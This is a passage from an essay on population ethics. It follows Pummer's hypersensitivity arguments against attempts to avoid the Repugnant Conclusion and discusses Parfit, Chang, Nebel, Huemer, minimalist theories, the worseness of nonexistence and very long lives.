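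Temkin's alternative is to keep the trades and give up Transitivity. But Pummer shows that we can reach the same conclusion without Transitivity by comparing every pain directly with two years of torture. Three years of torture are worse than two. It also seems that if enough of one pain is worse than two years of torture, enough of a barely milder pain must be as well. Applying this repeatedly, we conclude that enough hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Even after giving up Transitivity, Temkin could avoid this conclusion only by saying that at some point enough of one pain is worse than two years of torture, but no amount of a barely milder pain is.

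An opponent may suspect that the new premise is attractive only because it covertly relies on Transitivity. Pummer replies that the premise applies only to pains that differ slightly in intensity, and that its appeal comes from the idea that we should treat like cases alike. Temkin's more specific objection draws on a view he takes seriously, that how good or bad something is can depend on what we compare it with. If so, extra years might outweigh a slight difference in intensity when we compare two neighbouring pains, but not when we compare each of them with torture.

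Pummer points out that Temkin still finds Transitivity plausible despite this view, and can find the new premise plausible for the same reason. This reply is fair, but it does not show that the premise is true. Pummer concludes that the pain argument gives us at most a weak reason to reject Transitivity.

### Imprecision and parity

Parfit came to think that we could refuse the trades without saying that the larger populations would be worse. Some things are too different to compare precisely. A career as a doctor might be neither better nor worse for you than either of two careers as a writer, even though one of the writing careers is slightly more successful and therefore better than the other. Parfit calls the doctor's career and each writing career "imprecisely equally good". If neighbouring populations in the spectrum are at most imprecisely equally good, the last population can be worse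 than the first even though no single step makes things worse.

This makes the break in the series less abrupt, but the hypersensitivity remains. Ten trillion people at 50 would be radically better than ten billion at 50, while ten trillion at 49 would be only imprecisely as good as the ten billion. Pummer's derivation requires only that the ten trillion at 49 are not better than the ten billion at 50.

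Parfit faces another argument for the trades. Suppose we start with ten billion people at 100, raise them all to 101, and add a million times as many people at 95. Parfit agrees that this is better. Now suppose we change this so that everyone is at 99. The total is higher, nobody is worse off than anyone else, and the best-off people have lost only two points. If this is better too, Transitivity implies that it would be better to have a vast number of people at 99 than ten billion at 100. Parfit replies that the outcome of the second change is only imprecisely equally good. He admits that this is not plausible in itself, but accepts it because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible.

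In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo argues that Parfit's view leads to a conclusion almost as bad. Imprecision arises when lives differ in quality, so Fanciullo keeps the quality the same and shortens the lives. In the example, an enormous number of people each live for one ecstatic minute, exactly like a minute of an excellent life. Together they have more of this kind of life than the original ten billion, so their existence should be better. If we then add a hundred drab but worthwhile years to each life, and spread the ecstatic minute across them, the result should be better still. Parfit would then have to prefer a vast number of drab lives to ten billion excellent ones, as long as each drab life contained a minute of ecstasy.

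This argument is strongest if the quality of a life depends only on how it feels. Fanciullo suggests that a person living for one minute could have all the memories of a full life. But those memories would be false, like the beliefs of the person in Crisp's second life. Someone who values real friendship and achievement can deny that such a minute has the same quality as a minute in an excellent life. The best things in Parfit's account include loving deeply and bringing up children well, which nobody can do in a minute.

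Chang thinks Parfit's imprecise equality does not solve the problem, since we could presumably improve the larger population until it became better. She holds that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. The Upper West Side and SoHo might be on a par as places to live. They are not equally good, because one more coffee bar would improve the Upper West Side without making it better than SoHo.

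Chang argues that in some part of the spectrum, each population is on a par with the one before it. This fits the intuition that more people can compensate for a slight loss in quality of life. Without the extra people, the lower-quality population would be worse, and with them it is on a par. But the spectrum argument needs each trade to make things better, so on Chang's view it fails.

Another of Chang's arguments seems to create a problem for this solution. To show that neighbouring populations are comparable, Chang imagines a third population that combines the higher quality of life of one with the larger size of the other. This third population is better than the smaller one and differs only slightly in quality from the larger one. Chang argues that such a slight difference could not make two populations incomparable. Pummer uses the same three populations to derive hypersensitivity.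 If a slight difference in quality cannot turn "better" into "incomparable", it is hard to see how it could turn "radically better" into "on a par".

### Doubting the small steps

Nebel suggests that we might need at least two numbers to describe how good a life is, one for important goods, such as friendship and knowledge, and another for trivial ones, such as mild pleasures. Well-being would then not form a smooth scale of slightly different levels. When we add up lives, we add each number separately. A trillion lives with only mild pleasures would contain a great amount of trivial good but no important good. On Nebel's theory, a large enough advantage in important goods outweighs any amount of trivial good, so some number of excellent lives is better than any number of lives with only mild pleasures.

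For this to work, the important goods must not come in tiny amounts. Otherwise, we could reach a similar conclusion about a vast number of people with almost no friendship or knowledge. Nebel suggests two solutions. The most important good may be having a life that is meaningful or autonomous *enough*, which can't come in small amounts. Or it may be a combination of close relationships, understanding and achievement, so that any life that has it at all must be quite good. Hedonists cannot use this reply unless they think some pleasures or pains have this kind of priority over others.

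Pummer believes that he could restate the spectrum argument in terms of natural facts, such as slight differences in the intensity or duration of pleasure, but he does not show how. Parfit's own examples suggest one way to do this, using a series of people who stop developing at slightly younger ages, from adults down to newborn babies. If friendship and achievement disappear at some point in this series, a slight difference in development will make a very large difference in value. Because the small steps are now differences in people's abilities and circumstances, the argument no longer depends on whether their well-being changes gradually.

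Nebel also considers a series of very similar lives and appeals to incommensurability, the idea that some populations are neither better than, worse than, nor as good as others. But Nebel has since come to seriously doubt whether incommensurability is possible.

Parfit and Pummer both think we have to choose among implausible options. Parfit thinks the spectrum argument fails if denying one of its premises is less implausible than accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and he thinks denying Tradeoffs is less implausible. Pummer thinks our task is to find the least implausible answer. He does not tell us to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but he thinks the ways of avoiding repugnant conclusions are "far more implausible than most of us would like to believe".

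## Comparing populations of mixed lives and very long futures

A life can be barely worth living because it contains very little of anything, or because its great goods only just outweigh its great bads. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit separates these cases. In Drab Z, people's lives contain nothing bad and very little that is good. He had once suggested muzak and potatoes as the only good things there, but later thought this too simple, because some people could still live fairly well by composing poems in their heads. He therefore imagines much simpler beings, with pleasures like those of a grazing cow.

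In Roller-Coaster Z, people live as long as those with excellent lives and enjoy equally good things, but they also suffer so much that their lives are barely worth living. Parfit mentions this version but sets it aside, and his arguments are about Drab Z.

### When great goods barely outweigh great pain

The constraints in *Lopsided Lives* apply to some populations of mixed lives, though neither of Pummer's two chapters discusses such populations. For an example that is not Pummer's, suppose a life contains no pleasure, 900 points of pain, and 901 points of friendship, knowledge and other goods. If the points simply add, the life scores 1, and more than a trillion such lives have a greater total than ten billion lives at 100. They also contain more than 900 trillion points of pain.

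Under No Pleasure, No Well-Being, these lives are not worth living, so they cannot be an example of the Repugnant Conclusion. Hedonists go further and give each life a score of minus 900, so a hedonist who adds up scores considers this population a catastrophe. A pluralist who adds up scores ranks it above ten billion excellent lives.

The weaker constraint, which only limits how good a painful, pleasureless life can be, makes less difference. Each life can still score 1 unless the limit is below 1, and a limit on each life does not limit the total over many lives. A pluralist who agrees that the scientist in constant pain could never have a wonderful life may still have to say that enough people like her would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

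Small mistakes also matter more with mixed lives. If we have overrated the friendship and knowledge in each life by two points out of 901, each life scores minus 1, and a trillion of them total minus one trillion. A drab life that scores 1 and contains nothing bad would still be worth living after an error of the same proportion. The change in the total isn't hypersensitivity, because two points for each of a trillion people add up to a large difference.

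Some replies to the Repugnant Conclusion are weaker when the lives are mixed. Parfit objects to drab lives because the best things in life have disappeared from them, but a mixed life can contain deep friendships and great discoveries. Nebel's proposal to count important goods separately from trivial ones has the same limitation, unless it also gives special weight to severe pain. It is also harder to deny that small steps connect an excellent life to a mixed one. Even though friendship may not come in tiny amounts, we can keep the friendships the same and make the pain slightly longer or more intense at each step.

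*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and argues for ranking populations by total well-being. One of its arguments resembles the one that Parfit answered by appealing to imprecision, but it reaches a low level in two changes. We start with a million people at level 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds 99 million people at level 1. The second brings everyone to level 3. If both changes are improvements, a hundred million people at level 3 are better than a million at level 100.

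This argument depends only on the scores of lives, so it does not distinguish drab lives from mixed ones. Huemer supports the first change by saying that everyone who would exist in either population would rationally prefer it for their own sake. This is easy to believe of someone with a drab life that contains nothing bad. Whether it is true of someone who spends most of her life in pain depends on which theory of well-being is right.

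Huemer also suspects that bias explains much of the resistance to the Repugnant Conclusion. People may be imagining which world they would rather live in and ignoring how many others get to live. He makes the familiar point that we have little feeling for very large numbers. But when lives are mixed, someone who cannot picture a trillion small benefits also cannot picture 900 trillion points' worth of pain.

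### One very long life

The Repugnant Conclusion also has a version about a single life, which avoids any dispute about whether creating people is good. Parfit imagines repeatedly accepting a slightly lower quality of life in exchange for many more years, until we have an immensely long life with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops. He believes the best adult lives are better than such a life, however long it lasts.

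Hedonists cannot easily say that no length of mild pleasure would be better than 1,000 years of ecstasy. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer considers a constraint that would let them say this, called Not Enough Pleasure at Each Time, Limited Well-Being. It applies to painless lives with the same amount of pleasure at every moment, where that amount is positive but below some critical level. However long such a life lasts, its well-being cannot exceed a finite limit.

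But hedonists who adopt the constraint face the same choice as pluralists who adopt the pain constraints. They must accept either hypersensitivity at the critical level or a cap on what pleasure can add to any life.

One way out is to simplify hedonism further and say that only the intensity of pleasure matters, not how long it lasts. Epicurus may have held a view like this. It implies that one second of pleasure at intensity 1,000 is better than 10,000 years at intensity 999.99999. Pummer calls this implication plainly false. If the amount of pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration, the 10,000 years contain over 300 billion times as much pleasure as the one second.

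Pummer thinks hedonists can therefore let duration count and reject the constraint. The intuition that duration matters seems to him much stronger than the one that there is a limit to what mild pleasure can contribute. He thinks pluralists are in a worse position, because the intuitions in favour of knowledge and friendship are weaker than those about constant pain and hypersensitivity.

The example shows that duration matters, but not that it matters without limit. Someone could prefer the 10,000 years and still agree with Parfit about the baby. A hedonist who multiplies intensity by duration has to say that more than a million years at intensity 1 is better than 1,000 years at intensity 1,000. Many people will find this about as hard to accept as anything Pummer's argument commits pluralists to.

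### Populations with terrible lives

For readers who doubt that extra happy lives make the world better, Pummer suggests the Negative Repugnant Conclusion, which says that some number of people with lives just barely *not* worth living would be worse than ten billion people with far worse lives. If the two levels of well-being are minus 1 and minus 100, and we add up everyone's scores, more than a trillion people at minus 1 would be worse than ten billion at minus 100.

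The spectrum argument for this conclusion starts with ten billion terrible lives. At each step, everyone's life becomes slightly less bad, but there are many more people, so the outcome seems worse overall. Pummer points out that it is hard to deny that an outcome with far more people whose lives are equally bad would be far worse. It is therefore harder to reject one of the steps without hypersensitivity here than in the original argument.

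Another variant, the Very Repugnant Conclusion (Arrhenius, *The very repugnant conclusion*, 2003), says that a population of excellent lives can be worse than a population of terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living. Adding up scores leads to this conclusion too. Ten billion lives at minus 100 total minus one trillion, so adding more than two trillion lives at 1 brings the total above one trillion, which is the total for ten billion lives at 100.

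In the Very Repugnant Conclusion, some people suffer while others benefit. In a mixed life, the same person has both the pain and the friendships, so someone might accept trade-offs within a life but reject them between lives. But if the lives barely worth living are mixed, everyone in the supposedly better population suffers terribly.

### Denying that goods can make up for bads

One could avoid all these results by denying that anything good can make up for something bad. *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, by Teo Ajantaival, describes several theories of this kind, on which a life goes better only by containing less that is bad. According to tranquilism, cravings to change one's present experience are bad. According to antifrustrationism, which Christoph Fehige defends, frustrated preferences are bad, and creating a new preference in order to satisfy it achieves nothing. Other minimalist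 theories list several bads, such as ignorance and a lack of freedom.

Ajantaival argues that defenders of ordinary theories rarely justify the assumption that enough good can offset any bad. We all accept that a milder pain can be worth enduring to prevent a severe one, but the claim that pleasures nobody needed can make up for agony goes further. He adds that many people, when they examine their own experience, find nothing in pleasure that is the opposite of suffering. This last argument will not persuade anyone who thinks ecstasy feels good in a way that contentment does not.

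On a minimalist view, the life with 900 points of pain and 901 points of other goods has no positive value to offset the pain, so no number of such lives could be better than ten billion excellent lives with much less suffering. The view also rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because barely good lives cannot make up for terrible ones.

On this view, however, excellent lives lose most of their advantage over drab ones. Tranquilism counts dreamless sleep as an optimal state, so a day of love and discovery is no better in itself than a day of sleep, and is worse if it involves any craving. A simple being who dozes in the sun without any cravings would therefore have a better life than a happy person with a few ordinary troubles. Parfit would find this at least as repugnant as the Repugnant Conclusion, which he wanted to avoid.

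Minimalists who add up suffering also have to prefer some small hells to much larger near-paradises. A trillion almost perfect lives with one point of suffering each contain more total suffering than nine billion lives with 100 points each. Minimalists can avoid this preference by giving severe suffering priority over any amount of mild suffering, but if a series of small steps connects mild suffering to severe, they face hypersensitivity again.

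An empty world contains no suffering, so on a minimalist view no populated world could be better in itself. Ajantaival replies that lives can still be worth protecting because they help reduce other people's problems. This gives minimalists reasons to keep people alive now, but it makes the value of a long future depend on whether future people prevent more suffering than they experience.

### Never existing and the end of humanity

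Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter a great deal, and on its strong form they matter most. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the strong form, and Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, describes two ways to support it. The first is that we might make the future enormously better by ensuring that many more people with good lives exist, but it is controversial whether adding good lives is good in itself. The second is that we might improve the lives of whichever people will exist, and this argument does not depend on settling that dispute.

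In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer addresses one reason for giving less weight to people who might never exist. Suppose a bus kills Jane, who would otherwise have had another 80 good years. Most of us think this is worse for her. Now suppose Lucy would have had 80 good years, but her parents never conceived her. Many philosophers deny that this is worse for Lucy, because there is no Lucy for it to be worse for.

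Pummer's argument against them assumes that being a person depends on having enough of some property that comes in degrees, such as a psychological capacity, and that no further fact is involved. He also assumes that the more good life someone loses by dying, the worse their death is for them, with no upper limit on how bad it can be. He then compares two cases.

In the first case, a being has just enough of the capacity to be a person for one second before something destroys her. She would otherwise have developed further and had 80 good years. In the second case, the being has very slightly less of the capacity, so she never becomes a person, though she too would have had 80 good years. Only the first case involves a death. If only people who exist can lose out, the first case involves a great loss and the second involves none. We can widen this gap without limit by replacing the 80 years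 with 180, 1,080 or more. Pummer concludes that we should avoid this hypersensitivity to a slight difference in capacity by accepting that never existing can be worse for someone.

One reply is that dying is less bad for a being who is barely a person. This narrows the gap, but if the loss is a fixed fraction of the missed life, it becomes enormous when enough years are missed. Another reply is that the loss depends on how much of the capacity the being has, so it is nearly the same in both cases. Pummer observes that this still makes never existing worse for the second being. But it would not support the same claim about people who might have lived thousands of years from now, since no being has even a little of the capacity on their behalf. Pummer says he gives independent grounds for doubting this reply elsewhere.

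He also has to explain how anything can be worse for someone who never exists. One suggestion is that "Lucy" names a fully described life, which we can compare with an empty one. He favours the answer that merely possible people exist in some sense, although they never live concrete lives. He admits that this conflicts with common sense.

Pummer opens the chapter by asking whether preventing the destruction of everyone on the planet should be a top priority, perhaps a higher one than fighting global poverty. He says only that the answer depends largely on how much priority existing people should have over merely possible ones. A reader may infer that, if he is right, extinction could be worse for the vast number of people who would have had good lives, as well as for those it kills.

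By the same reasoning, it can be better for someone never to exist than to have a terrible life. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"*, agrees with Pummer that such comparisons make sense, and finds it obvious that creating someone only to be tortured for life is worse than creating nobody. This example supports Pummer less than it seems to, because his opponents can agree that the first outcome is worse but deny that it is worse *for* that person. To apply the reasoning to mixed lives, we would first have to decide whether those lives are worth living.

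Pummer's later work also gives some reason not to read him as saying that we must create as many happy people as possible. In his lecture *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024), he argues that the happiness in a life gives us a *permitting* reason to create it, which can help justify creating it but does not require us to. He thinks we can have a duty to create people whose lives contain less suffering instead of different people whose lives contain more, even if all their lives would be worth living.

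### One long life or many shorter ones

Very long futures also raise a problem for pluralists who limit how much knowledge, friendship and other nonhedonic goods can add to a life. With such a limit, the value of a stretch of experience can depend on whether it belongs to one life or several. Pummer calls this problem "life individuation hypersensitivity".

An example, which is not Pummer's, shows how it could arise. Suppose friendship and knowledge can add at most 1,000 points to one life, and each century of a painless 100,000 years contains enough of them to add 900 points to a life lasting only that century. If one person lives through all 100,000 years, these goods add at most 1,000 points. If a different person lives in each century, they add 900 points to each of 1,000 lives, for a total of 900,000.

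Suppose two centuries are part of the same life when memory and character connect them strongly enough. We can imagine two stretches of centuries that are almost alike, except that the connections are just strong enough in the first and very slightly too weak in the second. The knowledge and friendships are nearly the same, but the second stretch is worth about 900 times as much. A pluralist could deny that we should add up the scores of different lives, or that such slight differences could determine where one life ends and another begins.

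A limit that applies only to lives with enough pain has a similar effect. If it takes fifty years of agony to reach the critical amount, the limit applies to someone who suffers for sixty years but not to two people who suffer for thirty years each.

A reader can apply this problem to the future of humanity, though Pummer does not. If people come to live for thousands of years, a pluralist with a low limit may have to say that their future is worth far less than one with the same experiences spread over many shorter lives. A hedonist who adds up pleasure and pain gives both futures the same value.
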